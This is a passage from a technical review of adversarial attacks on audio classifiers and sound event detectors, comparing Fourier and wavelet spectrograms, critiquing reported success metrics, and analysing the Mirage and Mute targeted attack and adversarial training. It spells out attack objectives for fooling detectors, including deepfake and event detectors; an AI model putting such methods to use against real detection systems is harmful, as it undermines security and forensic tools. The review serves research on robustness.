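On urban scenes, FGSM's fooling rate was far higher than its targeted success rate in the same run. Roughly 85% of the altered recordings were misclassified, but only 14.67% were assigned the chosen class. An attack that ignored the target and spread its errors evenly would have produced that class about 9% of the time. This supports the view that the near-perfect FGSM scores in the 2022 environmental-sound paper count any error as a success.

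The lower rates on the transformer don't show that transformers are harder to attack, because the tasks also differed. The spoken words last one second and have 35 labels, while the other datasets have longer clips and ten labels. No network ran on more than one kind of task with the same settings as another network. The standard attacks were also weak. PGD used a step of 0.01 with a limit of 0.01, so it jumped between extremes instead of refining the perturbation. C&W used a fixed trade-off constant of 1 with no search, and 50 iterations is fewer than the median the instrument classifier required.

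The study reports no SNRs or listening results, so its success rates can't be compared at equal perturbation size. It also doesn't report the classifiers' accuracy on unperturbed sound passed through the codec, so some untargeted errors may come from the codec, though compression alone can't explain 97% success with a chosen class. C&W took 6 seconds for an UrbanSound8K clip and 13 seconds for a spoken word, while the generator took less than 7 milliseconds. The claim by Esmaeilpour and colleagues that optimising even a short waveform takes a great deal of computation no longer holds for clips of this length.

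*Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth* (2025) also applies targeted attacks to transformers that mark when each sound occurs. All of these experiments used Fourier-based features or networks that take raw samples as input. No published attack seems to have computed its gradient through a wavelet spectrogram back to the waveform, although the calculation is no harder. The evidence on wavelet classifiers therefore still comes from attacks that altered the spectrogram array directly.

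## How many iterations attacks need on Fourier and wavelet spectrograms

The main comparison of Fourier and wavelet spectrograms under attack is a 2022 study by Esmaeilpour and colleagues. They conclude that wavelet input makes a classifier more accurate and increases the computation needed to attack it, and that more accurate classifiers are generally easier to fool. In their tests, attacks needed roughly twice as many gradient computations on wavelet input as on Fourier input, but this doesn't show that wavelet classifiers withstand a perturbation of a given size any better.

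### One network, six attacks and their budgets

A separate ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network with shortcuts between layers, was trained for each dataset and each way of computing the spectrogram. The datasets were ESC-10, ESC-50 and UrbanSound8K, enlarged with four pitch-shifted copies of every recording. Training and validation used 70% of the data, and accuracy was measured on the other 30%.

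They then ran FGSM, DeepFool, both versions of BIM, the saliency map attack and the Carlini-Wagner attack on batches of 200 spectrograms for ESC-10 and 100 for the larger datasets. DeepFool could use 100 to 1,000 iterations, in steps of 100. The Carlini-Wagner attack had 1, 3, 7 or 9 search steps for the trade-off constant c, with 25, 100, 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 iterations in each.

An attack's computational effort is measured by the number of gradient computations it needs to reach a valid adversarial spectrogram. FGSM always has a count of 1, so one computation must cover a whole batch. If an attack runs until it succeeds on every spectrogram in a batch, a few difficult recordings determine the count for the whole batch.

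The largest Carlini-Wagner budget allows 9 × 5,000 = 45,000 gradients, but the highest average in the study is 4,879. One reason is early stopping. The other is that the published counts are averages over 20 budgets, many of them small. The budgets combine four numbers of search steps with five iteration limits and range from 25 gradients to 45,000. Eleven of them allow fewer than 4,879. If all 20 had equal weight and no run stopped early, the average would be 8,125.

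Averaging over budgets can also hide differences between recordings. A recording that needs 300 gradients and one that needs 30,000 both use 25 under the smallest budget. The paper doesn't give counts for individual budgets, so readers can't tell how often an attack succeeded early and how often it ran out of iterations.

These counts are far higher than the medians of 51 to 72 iterations that Prinz and Flexer needed for most of their targeted attacks on musical instrument classifiers. But Prinz and Flexer stopped each attack at its first success and did not search over c.

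### Twice as many gradients

The table shows the Carlini-Wagner results. Each range covers the settings the researchers tried: four sampling rates for MFCCs, three Fourier transform sizes for STFT and mel spectrograms, and two sampling rates for wavelets. The fooling score is the paper's "AUC score", which may not be the share of spectrograms misclassified.

| Dataset | Input | Accuracy | Fooling score | Gradients | Mean gradients |
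|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-10 | MFCC | 70.1–73.2% | 0.930–0.991 | 1,149–1,471 | 1,350 |
| ESC-10 | STFT | 80.6–85.2% | 0.873–0.991 | 1,415–2,008 | 1,718 |
| ESC-10 | Mel | 77.0–84.7% | 0.864–0.978 | 1,646–2,011 | 1,850 |
| ESC-10 | Wavelet | 82.0–85.7% | 0.922–0.948 | 4,205–4,439 | 4,322 |
| ESC-50 | MFCC | 67.3–70.2% | 0.943–0.967 | 2,318–2,744 | 2,530 |
| ESC-50 | STFT | 82.4–84.5% | 0.962–0.990 | 1,995–2,412 | 2,253 |
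| ESC-50 | Mel | 80.0–84.0% | 0.914–0.971 | 2,119–2,675 | 2,344 |
| ESC-50 | Wavelet | 80.3–86.0% | 0.923–0.924 | 3,981–4,575 | 4,278 |
| UrbanSound8K | MFCC | 69.3–71.3% | 0.937–0.971 | 2,791–3,805 | 3,107 |
| UrbanSound8K | STFT | 90.6–92.2% | 0.954–0.967 | 2,569–3,342 | 3,061 |
| UrbanSound8K | Mel | 86.0–90.2% | 0.908–0.930 | 2,758–3,521 | 3,126 |
| UrbanSound8K | Wavelet | 91.8–94.7% | 0.932–0.943 | 4,684–4,879 | 4,782 |

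On each dataset, the lowest wavelet count is above the highest count for any Fourier-based input. The other iterative attacks show a similar difference. The next table gives the mean number of gradients for each attack, with the three datasets weighted equally.

| Attack | MFCC | STFT | Mel | Wavelet | Wavelet relative to STFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 227 | 268 | 277 | 529 | 2.0 times |
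| BIM-a | 210 | 274 | 296 | 624 | 2.3 times |
| BIM-b | 328 | 348 | 356 | 741 | 2.1 times |
| Saliency map | 263 | 342 | 384 | 651 | 1.9 times |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2,329 | 2,344 | 2,440 | 4,461 | 1.9 times |

The wavelet mean is also the highest for every attack on each dataset. Different sampling rates don't explain this, because at 8 and 16 kHz, where MFCC and wavelet classifiers can be compared directly, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed 1.3 to 3.1 times as many gradients on wavelets as on MFCCs.

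Esmaeilpour and colleagues also write that STFT classifiers need "considerably higher" numbers of gradients than MFCC classifiers. This is true on ESC-10, where STFT had the higher mean for all five iterative attacks. The evidence is mixed on the larger datasets, where the Carlini-Wagner attack had a lower mean for STFT than for MFCCs (2,253 versus 2,530 on ESC-50, and 3,061 versus 3,107 on UrbanSound8K).

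Doubling the count does little to hinder an attacker with time to spare. In the codec experiment described earlier, 50 Carlini-Wagner iterations on an UrbanSound8K clip took about 6 seconds. At that speed, 3,061 gradients would take about six minutes and 4,782 just under ten. The attack also still works, as all but two of the study's 216 fooling scores for the four kinds of input are above 0.9. Both exceptions are for Fourier-based classifiers.

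### Why a costly attack can still need only a small change

*AttackBench* (2024) sorts attacks into the two kinds described earlier, those that work within a fixed perturbation limit and those that look for the smallest perturbation. Neither kind measures robustness by the number of gradients computed.

Suppose classifier A's boundary is at distance 1 from a recording, but the attack follows a winding path and needs 4,000 gradients to find it. Classifier B's boundary is at distance 3, but the gradient points toward it from the start, so the attack needs only 1,000. With a perturbation limit of 2 and enough iterations, the attack fools A but not B. A is therefore less robust than B, even though finding its boundary takes four times as many gradients.

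The 2022 study doesn't report the average perturbation size for each representation, which would show whether wavelet classifiers resemble A. Its fooling scores can't show this either, because FGSM and BIM had no upper limit on ε. Sallo and colleagues found that without a limit on the attacker's budget, fooling rates could exceed 90% even for classifiers retrained on adversarial examples. Scores above 0.9 are therefore expected for almost any classifier in such a test, and small differences between them are weak evidence about robustness.

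The step length also affects the count. Reaching a boundary at distance 0.4 takes 40 steps of 0.01 or 20 steps of 0.02. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, the scale of the logits has a similar effect, because smaller logits require a larger c. If the search for c starts too low, logits a tenth as large require three or four more doublings, which add 3,000 or 4,000 gradients at 1,000 iterations each, even though the boundary hasn't moved. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) makes the general point that having to tune c makes the attack inefficient. But the scale of the logits can't be the whole explanation, because BIM uses only the sign of the gradient and also needed about twice as many iterations on wavelets.

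The settings also seem to have varied between runs. With the same settings, BIM-a can't need more gradients than BIM-b, because it stops at its first success. Yet BIM-a used more for 7 of the 27 MFCC, STFT and wavelet classifiers. On UrbanSound8K with 8 kHz wavelets, for example, BIM-a used 841 gradients and BIM-b used 738.

Besides using a different transform, Esmaeilpour and colleagues applied an additional logarithmic scaling to the wavelet spectrograms as part of data augmentation. They also report that attacks, mainly the saliency map and Carlini-Wagner attacks, needed fewer gradients to reach similar scores without augmentation of the recordings. Data preparation could therefore explain some of the extra iterations that attacks needed on the wavelet classifiers.

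Drawing the spectrograms in a colour space based on hue, saturation and brightness, instead of the usual red, green and blue, lowered the average fooling scores to between 0.61 and 0.88. It also lowered accuracy, in most cases by more than ten percentage points. On UrbanSound8K, the change reversed the wavelet classifier's advantage and made it the easiest of the four to fool, with a score of 0.88, compared with 0.75 for STFT, 0.69 for mel spectrograms and 0.61 for MFCCs. The change of colour space affected the scores much more than the choice between Fourier and wavelet transforms did.

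### Sampling rate, window length and mother wavelet

For MFCCs, a sampling rate of 8 kHz gave the highest accuracy on ESC-10 and UrbanSound8K, and 16 kHz gave the highest on ESC-50. The highest rate, 24 kHz, gave the lowest accuracy on all three. The Carlini-Wagner count showed no consistent trend with sampling rate, peaking at 22.05 kHz on ESC-10, 24 kHz on ESC-50 and 16 kHz on UrbanSound8K.

Esmaeilpour and colleagues explain the accuracies in two contradictory ways. In their 2020 preprint, they suggest that a low sampling rate makes useful features harder to learn because it removes high frequencies. It's true that a recording sampled at 8 kHz can't contain anything above 4 kHz, but by this explanation the results should be worst at 8 kHz, where two of the three datasets had their best. In 2022 they suggest instead that a high sampling rate filters out low frequencies, but raising the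 sampling rate doesn't do that.

A simpler explanation is that the number of frames also changed. With a fixed hop of 1,024 samples, a five-second clip has about 39 frames at a sampling rate of 8 kHz and 117 at 24 kHz, and the program then resizes both arrays to 128 columns. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the frequency range.

For wavelet spectrograms, going from 8 to 16 kHz raised the number of Carlini-Wagner iterations on all three datasets, by 4% to 15%. Accuracy fell on ESC-10 and UrbanSound8K but rose from 80.3% to 86.0% on ESC-50. The paper's text says 8 kHz was better for ESC-50, but its table contradicts this.

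The size of the Fourier transform had a larger effect on the number of iterations. Increasing it from 512 to 1,024 samples raised the number the Carlini-Wagner attack needed against the STFT classifiers by 42% on ESC-10, 18% on ESC-50 and 27% on UrbanSound8K. A further increase to 2,048 lowered the number on ESC-10 and changed it by less than 3% on the other two datasets. Accuracy was highest at 1,024 on the ESC datasets and at 2,048 on UrbanSound8K.

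The researchers also varied how they computed the MFCCs. Keeping only 13 coefficients per frame, rather than 20 or more, reduced accuracy by 14% on average, and attacks needed fewer gradients to reach a score of 0.9. Turning off the normalisation of the cosine transform reduced accuracy by 7% and the number of gradients attacks needed by 8.5%.

They compared three mother wavelets: the complex Morlet, the step-shaped Haar wavelet, and the Mexican hat, which has a single peak with a dip on either side. The scores in the table are averages over the six attacks.

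| Mother wavelet | ESC-10 accuracy | ESC-10 score | ESC-50 accuracy | ESC-50 score | UrbanSound8K accuracy | UrbanSound8K score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haar | 82.14% | 0.951 | 83.08% | 0.922 | 91.22% | 0.962 |
| Mexican hat | 84.51% | 0.942 | 84.33% | 0.934 | 93.48% | 0.956 |
| Complex Morlet | 85.67% | 0.956 | 85.97% | 0.954 | 95.17% | 0.961 |

The complex Morlet wavelet gave the most accurate classifiers. Esmaeilpour and colleagues also report that it was the most vulnerable. This holds for the two ESC datasets, but the Haar wavelet's vulnerability score was slightly higher on UrbanSound8K. They don't compare gradient counts across the three wavelets, so the doubling in gradient computations is known only for the complex Morlet.

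The Morlet scores are hard to reconcile with the main wavelet results, which also use the complex Morlet. The highest score for any single attack in those results is 0.951, so an average over the same six attacks couldn't exceed that, yet the averages here are 0.954 to 0.961. The wavelet parameters may have differed, because the researchers averaged this comparison over several of them. By these scores, wavelet classifiers are easier to fool than the average MFCC classifier on every dataset, but in the main results they are harder to fool. The claim that wavelets are slightly more robust by fooling score therefore depends on which results one uses.

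An earlier study by the same group had mixed results. In 2019, Esmaeilpour and colleagues attacked AlexNet and GoogLeNet, two older image networks, with FGSM, both versions of BIM and the Carlini-Wagner attack. On ESC-50, the average fooling rates were 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points lower for wavelet spectrograms than for images combining STFT, MFCC and a third representation. On UrbanSound8K, they were slightly higher for wavelet spectrograms.

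### Are more accurate classifiers easier to fool?

The claimed inverse relation between accuracy and robustness nearly always holds when only the settings of one representation change. For MFCCs on ESC-10, accuracy falls from 73.2% to 70.1% across the four sampling rates, and the fooling score, averaged over six attacks, falls in the same order from 0.967 to 0.933. Counting mel spectrograms, 39 pairs of settings share the same dataset and representation. In 38 of them, the more accurate classifier has the higher average fooling score. If accuracy and fooling score were unrelated, this would be true of about half the pairs.

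The relation does not hold between representations. The table gives the mean accuracy over all settings and then the mean fooling score over all settings and attacks.

| Input | ESC-10 | ESC-50 | UrbanSound8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFCC | 71.9%, 0.945 | 69.3%, 0.951 | 70.2%, 0.944 |
| STFT | 82.7%, 0.961 | 83.4%, 0.969 | 91.5%, 0.962 |
| Mel | 81.1%, 0.942 | 82.2%, 0.953 | 88.6%, 0.943 |
| Wavelet | 83.9%, 0.930 | 83.2%, 0.929 | 93.3%, 0.931 |

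Wavelet classifiers are 12 to 23 percentage points more accurate than MFCC classifiers, yet they have lower fooling scores and take more computation to attack. The MFCC classifiers with 13 coefficients are another exception, since Esmaeilpour and colleagues describe them as both inaccurate and extremely vulnerable. On ESC-50, STFT classifiers are marginally more accurate on average than wavelet classifiers, so the claim that wavelets give the highest accuracy on all three datasets holds there for the best single classifier of each type but not for the averages.

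Results were also mixed across networks. All six alternatives to ResNet-18 that the researchers tested had lower average accuracy and lower fooling scores, consistent with the inverse relation, but attacks on them needed 21% to 51% fewer gradients. AlexNet, for instance, was more robust than ResNet-18 by fooling score, which was about 12 points lower, but less robust by the number of gradients needed, which was 31% lower.

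Esmaeilpour and colleagues offer two explanations for the relation. One is that an attack's results depend on settings such as the number of iterations and the search for c. That alone wouldn't make accurate classifiers look more vulnerable, but it could if the researchers had tuned the attacks on their best classifiers and reused the settings on the others. The researchers don't say how they chose the settings.

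Their other explanation is that an accurate network has learned to group recordings of the same class and separate different classes, which gives the attacker a larger space to search for "pinholes", especially where class boundaries lie close together. This is possible, but greater separation could just as easily make the attack harder, because a typical recording should then be further from the nearest boundary and need a larger perturbation to cross it. Measuring the smallest successful perturbation for each classifier would test the explanation directly.

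Errors the classifier already makes on unaltered recordings don't explain the pattern, because they would raise the fooling rate of the less accurate classifier, and the study found a higher rate for the more accurate one. The pattern within each representation is therefore real in these data but unexplained, and it doesn't establish that improving accuracy causes vulnerability. The 2020 preprint also describes the relation between accuracy and robustness inconsistently. Its abstract calls the relation inverse, but its conclusion calls it "covariant", which would mean that the two rise together.

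### What a fair comparison would hold constant

A fair comparison would use the same recordings, training procedure, network and image size for every representation, and repeat the training several times to show how much the results vary by chance. It would also apply the same rescaling, since taking a logarithm or changing the colour space can alter the outcome by itself. The attack would target the same wrong class for each recording and use the same success criterion and stopping rule.

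The perturbation limit is harder to equalise. A change of eight grey levels affects the sound differently in a wavelet spectrogram than in an STFT spectrogram, and many altered spectrograms don't correspond to any sound. Optimising both attacks on the waveform, with a minimum SNR of, say, 40 dB, would put them on the same scale. The researchers could then report the targeted success rate at several limits and several numbers of gradient steps. If wavelet classifiers did better only when the attack had few steps, they would be slower to attack but no more robust.

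Newer methods for images already measure how quickly an attack converges separately from how large a perturbation it ends up with. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) plots robustness against perturbation size and builds groups of attacks for three query budgets. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* counts the queries an attack needs to come within 10% of the perturbation size it reaches after 1,000 queries. Applying these methods to spectrograms would separate the two quantities there as well.

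No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared Fourier and wavelet input in this way. The closest, *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (Uddin, Farooq and Malik, 2025), tested six fake-speech detectors that take raw audio as input and six that take spectrograms. It measured their performance by AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, so a lower value means a more successful attack. Without an attack, the average AUC was 0.75 for raw audio and 0.86 for spectrograms. Projected gradient descent reduced these averages to 0.09 and about 0.35.

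Each detector that Uddin and colleagues compare has its own network, so the smaller fall for spectrograms may come from the networks and not from the input, although they call the comparison "apple-to-apple". One of the spectrogram detectors uses the constant-Q transform, which, like a wavelet transform, uses shorter windows for higher frequencies. Because its network also differs from the others, its results can't isolate the effect of the transform.

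*AWARE* (2025) shows that changing only the front end is feasible for a detector of hidden audio watermarks, which it tested on mel spectrograms and, in a variant, directly on STFT magnitudes. After MP3 compression, the detector misread 0.1% of watermark bits with the mel step and 1.4% without it. After one kind of resynthesis, it misread 1.6% with the mel step and 53% without it, the latter no better than guessing. These were ordinary edits to the sound rather than attacks computed from gradients, so the results don't show which front end would resist a white-box attacker.

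## Targeted attacks on detectors that report several sounds at once

The classifiers discussed so far give each recording or segment one label. A sound event detector reports which sounds occur and when, including overlapping sounds, such as a dog barking while someone speaks. The target of an attack is then a whole pattern of sounds over time, and an attack can make the chosen change but cause errors in the rest of the pattern.

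### One probability per sound and frame

Mesaros, Heittola and colleagues (2021), in *Sound Event Detection*, describe the usual design. A network reads a log-mel spectrogram and computes a separate probability for every class in every short stretch of time. For frame n and class c, the sigmoid function turns the logit z into

$$p_{n,c}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{n,c}}}$$

Unlike softmax probabilities, a detector's class probabilities don't have to sum to one, so any number of classes can be active in a frame. A single-label classifier with three classes has three possible outputs, while a detector with three classes and four frames has 2¹² = 4,096.

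A threshold determines which cells of this grid count as active. The simplest choice is 0.5, but *Post-Processing Independent Evaluation of Sound Event Detection Systems* (2023) and *Sound Event Bounding Boxes* (2024) allow a separate threshold for each class. The program then merges consecutive active frames into an event with a start and an end.

The probabilities often jump from frame to frame, which would break one event into fragments. *Frequency Dynamic Convolutions for Sound Event Detection* (2025) therefore applies a median filter, which replaces each value with the median of the values around it. Other systems discard implausibly short events and fill short gaps. For example, Mesaros and colleagues consider 500 milliseconds too short for a passing car.

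Smoothing removes very short changes, including those an attacker makes. A median filter five frames long removes an inserted event of two frames and closes a gap of two frames in a long event, so the attacker has to change at least three frames in a row.

Detectors also use the sound before and after a frame to identify the sounds in it. A one-second perturbation can therefore change the output outside that second, and the unaltered sound on either side can weaken the attack.

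### A chosen pattern as the target

The objective for these attacks comes from work on images with several labels. *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (Song, Jin and colleagues, 2019) defines a targeted attack by two sets of labels, one to flip and one to keep, and lets any remaining labels change freely. Its version of the Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus λ times a penalty for each label on the wrong side of its threshold. The search multiplies λ by ten or halves it, depending on whether the last attempt worked. The program keeps the perturbation that satisfies the most conditions, so an attack can partly succeed.

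In a detector, each cell of the grid is a label. Let T be the cells the attacker wants to change, y* their chosen values (1 to add a sound, 0 to remove it) and ŷ the detector's output for the unaltered recording a. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\tau}\ \sum_{(n,c)\in T}\ell\big(p_{n,c}(a+\delta),\,y^*_{n,c}\big)+\alpha\sum_{(n,c)\notin T}\ell\big(p_{n,c}(a+\delta),\,\hat y_{n,c}\big)$$

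$$\ell(p,y)=-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

The first sum rewards the chosen change, and the second, the preservation loss, penalises changes anywhere else, with weight α. The gradient of ℓ with respect to a logit is p − y. If ŷ holds the original probabilities, this gradient is zero in every preserved cell at the start, so a single gradient step from the unaltered recording would be the same with or without the second sum. The preservation loss then takes effect only in an iterative attack, after the other outputs have begun to drift.

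*Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2022) compares attacks on images with and without such a term. In one example, an attack that ignored the other labels removed the label "bicycle" from a photograph, but with a limit of 0.125 or more it also removed "person". Preserving every other label, however, can make the output contradict itself. If "bicycle" disappears while "wheeled vehicle" stays and no other wheeled vehicle is present, a simple consistency check can expose the attack. Mahmood and Elhamifar therefore add related labels to the set to be changed. A sound detector with both a "vehicle" and a "car" class would present the same problem.

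Other attackers want the model to output as many labels as possible. *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* (2024) reports that some attacks on images could make a model output most or all labels, and that iterative attacks produced more labels than one-step attacks did.

### Three sounds in four frames

Suppose a detector recognises alarms, speech and barking, with a threshold of 0.5. The recording contains speech in frames 1 to 3 and a bark in frame 4. The attacker wants the detector to also report an alarm in frames 2 and 3, with the other ten cells unchanged. The table compares two made-up perturbations, both within the limit.

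| Probability | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, unaltered | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Speech, unaltered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Bark, unaltered | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Alarm, perturbation A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Speech, perturbation A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Bark, perturbation A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Alarm, perturbation B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
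| Speech, perturbation B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Bark, perturbation B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Perturbation A makes the detector report an alarm with high confidence, but the alarm starts one frame early, and the detector stops reporting speech after frame 1 and no longer reports the bark. Perturbation B makes it report the alarm with less confidence and changes no other decision. The two sums of the objective are given below, with the detector's original yes-or-no decisions as ŷ.

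| | Chosen change | Preservation | Total with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered recording | 4.61 | 1.17 | 5.78 |
| Perturbation A | 0.21 | 5.51 | 5.72 |
| Perturbation B | 0.71 | 1.78 | 2.49 |

If the attack omits the second sum, A has the lower total, 0.21 against 0.71. With the second sum included, B has the lower total once α exceeds about 0.13. Above about 6.4, the unaltered recording has the lowest total of the three, because even B's small side effects then outweigh its effect on the alarm. The attacker therefore has to tune α, much like the trade-off constant c in the Carlini-Wagner attack.

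### The Mirage and Mute attack

*Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth*, an October 2025 preprint, applies this objective to sound. Its white-box attack alters the waveform to add an event ("Mirage") or remove one ("Mute").

The researchers describe their attack as the first on detectors of overlapping sounds. Earlier gradient attacks, such as those in *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (2019), were aimed at classifiers, and *Audio Attacks and Defenses against AED Systems* (2021) tested background and white noise on networks that detect a specific sound. But in a master's thesis from May 2025, *Adversarial attacks and robustness in deep neural networks for sound event detection*, Alexandropoulos had already attacked event detectors with two gradient-free search methods. The claim is safer if limited to white-box attacks that aim at a chosen pattern.

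The attack changes only the samples within the target event's time span. The paper gives the update as a BIM step on the weighted sum of the two losses, but its settings list Adam as the optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.001. It doesn't give the number of iterations.

The researchers attacked two detectors, a convolutional recurrent network (CRNN) that won a detection challenge in 2017 and a newer transformer called ATST-SED. They used recordings from TUT-SED, cut into 25-second clips, and DESED, which has 10-second clips. They drew 1,000 samples and changed three seconds of one class in each. After trying eight values of α and ten values of the perturbation limit τ, they chose α = 10 and τ = 0.02 for the CRNN, and α = 50 and τ = 0.05 for ATST-SED. If the audio amplitudes run from −1 to 1, these limits are 2% and 5% of full scale.

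It isn't clear how strongly these weights protect the other cells, because the code may not add up the losses as the formulas do. Under the formulas, α = 10 makes each preserved cell count ten times as much as a target cell. If the code averages each loss instead, as software often does, a preserved cell in the CRNN test counts about a fifth as much as a target cell, because there are about 49 times as many preserved cells.

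The comparison covers three earlier attacks. C&W, Carlini and Wagner's speech attack, perturbs the whole clip. FAAG perturbs only a segment, and ARO uses acoustic features to help its adversarial examples transfer to other models. In the table, "success" is the share of target cells that took the chosen value, and "side effects" is the share of all other cells that changed. Editing precision, which the researchers introduce, is the share of all cells that end up as the attacker wanted. The F1 score in the last column is not in the paper but is calculated from its figures.

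| Detector | Attack | Success | Side effects | SNR | Editing precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN | C&W | 91.30% | 12.23% | 12.96 dB | 87.84% | 0.23 |
| CRNN | FAAG | 76.65% | 2.13% | 19.42 dB | 97.45% | 0.55 |
| CRNN | ARO | 92.79% | 14.56% | 10.00 dB | 85.59% | 0.20 |
| CRNN | Mirage and Mute | 81.81% | 5.18% | 20.16 dB | 94.56% | 0.38 |
| ATST-SED | C&W | 99.11% | 3.57% | 9.32 dB | 96.51% | 0.63 |
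| ATST-SED | FAAG | 50.86% | 0.52% | 13.55 dB | 98.03% | 0.61 |
| ATST-SED | ARO | 99.20% | 3.55% | 7.28 dB | 96.53% | 0.63 |
| ATST-SED | Mirage and Mute | 91.77% | 0.67% | 13.55 dB | 99.11% | 0.86 |

### Why doing nothing scores 98%

Editing precision hardly depends on whether the attack works, because target cells make up so little of the grid. The figures in the table imply that they made up 2% of it for the CRNN and 3% for ATST-SED. This fits a target of three seconds of one class, in a 25-second clip with six classes for the CRNN and a 10-second clip with ten classes for ATST-SED. An attacker who returned the recording unaltered would get every target cell wrong and every other cell right, and would score 98% on the CRNN and 97% on ATST-SED.

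By this measure, all four attacks on the CRNN do worse than no attack. The same happens in the alarm example, where perturbation A gets 8 of 12 cells right and the unaltered recording gets 10. The headline figure of 94.56% is therefore a poor score, while 99.11% for ATST-SED is an improvement on 97%.

The F1 score inspired the researchers' metric, but F1 doesn't count cells that were correctly left unchanged. It is twice the number of successful changes, divided by the sum of that doubled number and the numbers of failed and unintended changes, so an attack that changes nothing scores zero. Mirage and Mute is clearly the best attack by F1 on ATST-SED. On the CRNN it comes second to FAAG because it changed about 2.5 non-target cells for every target cell, compared with about one for every five target cells on ATST-SED.

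The results don't isolate the effect of the preservation loss. Mirage and Mute has far fewer side effects than C&W, but it also perturbs a much shorter stretch of sound. FAAG, which is also local, had even fewer side effects, though it failed more often. The tests with different values of α provide better evidence. In those tests, fewer side effects came with less success, but the results are shown only as curves.

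The 81.81% success rate is measured per cell, so it doesn't show what share of events the attack fully added or removed. The attack could have changed every cell in most clips and none in the rest, or about four-fifths of the cells in each clip. These two cases would give different events after smoothing, and the paper reports no success rate for whole events.

The tables also don't separate added sounds from removed ones. Ntalampiras found that hiding a gunshot was much harder than faking one, and these experiments could have tested whether the same is true of newer networks. FAAG's success rate of about 51% on ATST-SED may reflect such a difference. If half the edits were deletions, an attack that managed only one kind of edit would score about 50%, but the paper doesn't give the proportions.

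### Loudness, several edits and disturbances

Mirage and Mute has higher SNRs largely because they are averaged over the whole clip, most of which is untouched. If a recording is equally loud throughout, an SNR of 20.16 dB over 25 seconds corresponds to about 11 dB in the three altered seconds. For ATST-SED, 13.55 dB over ten seconds corresponds to about 8.3 dB. C&W spreads its perturbation over the whole clip, at 12.96 and 9.32 dB, so within the altered seconds the Mirage and Mute perturbation is probably one or two decibels louder. Mirage and Mute provides sound examples but reports no listening test.

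Mirage and Mute also tests three random two-second edits in the same clip. Its attack had a success rate of 82.96% on the CRNN and 96.57% on ATST-SED, with side effects of 4.53% and 1.06%. On ATST-SED, the side effects of C&W rose from 3.57% to 9.22%, so the advantage of Mirage and Mute on that detector grew with the number of edits. With ten edits, the editing precision of Mirage and Mute was still about 90% on the CRNN and 96% on ATST-SED.

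The two attacks differed too much to support the researchers' conclusion that the older CRNN, perhaps because it combines several models, is more robust than ATST-SED. The attack on the CRNN had a limit of 0.02 and the attack on ATST-SED a limit of 0.05, which allows a perturbation 8 dB stronger. The weights also differed, and the recordings probably did too.

Simple processing of the altered sound weakened the attack on ATST-SED. Converting the sound to a lower sampling rate and back cut the success rate from 91.77% to 50.85%. Replacing each sample with the median of three neighbouring samples cut it to 56.76%, and averaging three samples cut it to 62.85%. Adding random noise only reduced it to 80.87%. On the CRNN, success stayed above 70% in every case. The researchers say the attack keeps significant efficacy, which is fair for the CRNN but generous for ATST-SED, a transformer, because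 nearly half its target cells did not take the chosen value after the sampling-rate conversion.

The researchers ran all of these tests digitally, without playing the altered sounds through a loudspeaker or recording them with a microphone, and they computed each perturbation for a recording they already had. In their limitations section, they discuss the weaknesses of detectors but no limits of the attack itself, although they concede elsewhere that no method edits every sample perfectly. No reply or follow-up experiment seems to have appeared in 2026, and the first author's web page lists *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth* only as a preprint.

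## Attacks on retrained classifiers and attacks carried to other models

A defender can compute attacks while training a classifier and teach it to give the altered spectrograms their correct labels. Ordinary training looks for weights w that make the loss small on the recordings as they are. This method, adversarial training, looks for weights that keep the loss small after the worst change within a limit:

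$$\min_{w}\ \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|\delta_n\|\le\varepsilon} J(x_n+\delta_n,\,y_n;\,w)$$

For each batch, the program attacks the current network and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered spectrograms, using their true labels. A training step takes eleven gradient computations with ten iterations of PGD and two with FGSM, compared with one in ordinary training.

### Six networks and four kinds of input

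Sallo and colleagues chose FGSM to save time and memory. They start from a weighted loss,

$$J'=\alpha\,J(x,y)+(1-\alpha)\,J(x',y)$$

and then set it equal to J(x′, y) alone. This amounts to α = 0, which would drop the unaltered spectrograms from training, yet they also write that they added the altered ones to the original dataset. They don't say whether the program recomputed the altered spectrograms as the weights changed. If it didn't, the network learned to resist perturbations made for weights it no longer had.

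GoogLeNet, AlexNet, VGG-16 and three sizes of ResNet, all developed for images, were retrained on ESC-50 and UrbanSound8K. Their input was an STFT or wavelet spectrogram, either alone or combined with tonnetz features, which describe a sound's harmony at each moment. Five white-box attacks and one black-box attack were then run against them, each with as much budget as it needed to reach a score of 0.9. DeepFool could use up to 600 iterations and the saliency map attack up to 1,000.

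The table gives averages calculated from the six networks' figures. The last column compares the perturbation the attacks needed after retraining with what they needed before, both at a score above 0.9.

| Dataset | Input | Accuracy before | Loss from retraining | Fooling score, L2 limit of 3 | Perturbation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | STFT | 67.5% | 10.3 | 52.6% | 1.92 |
| ESC-50 | Wavelet | 68.9% | 13.6 | 53.0% | 1.85 |
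| ESC-50 | STFT and tonnetz | 68.2% | 23.3 | 53.7% | 1.94 |
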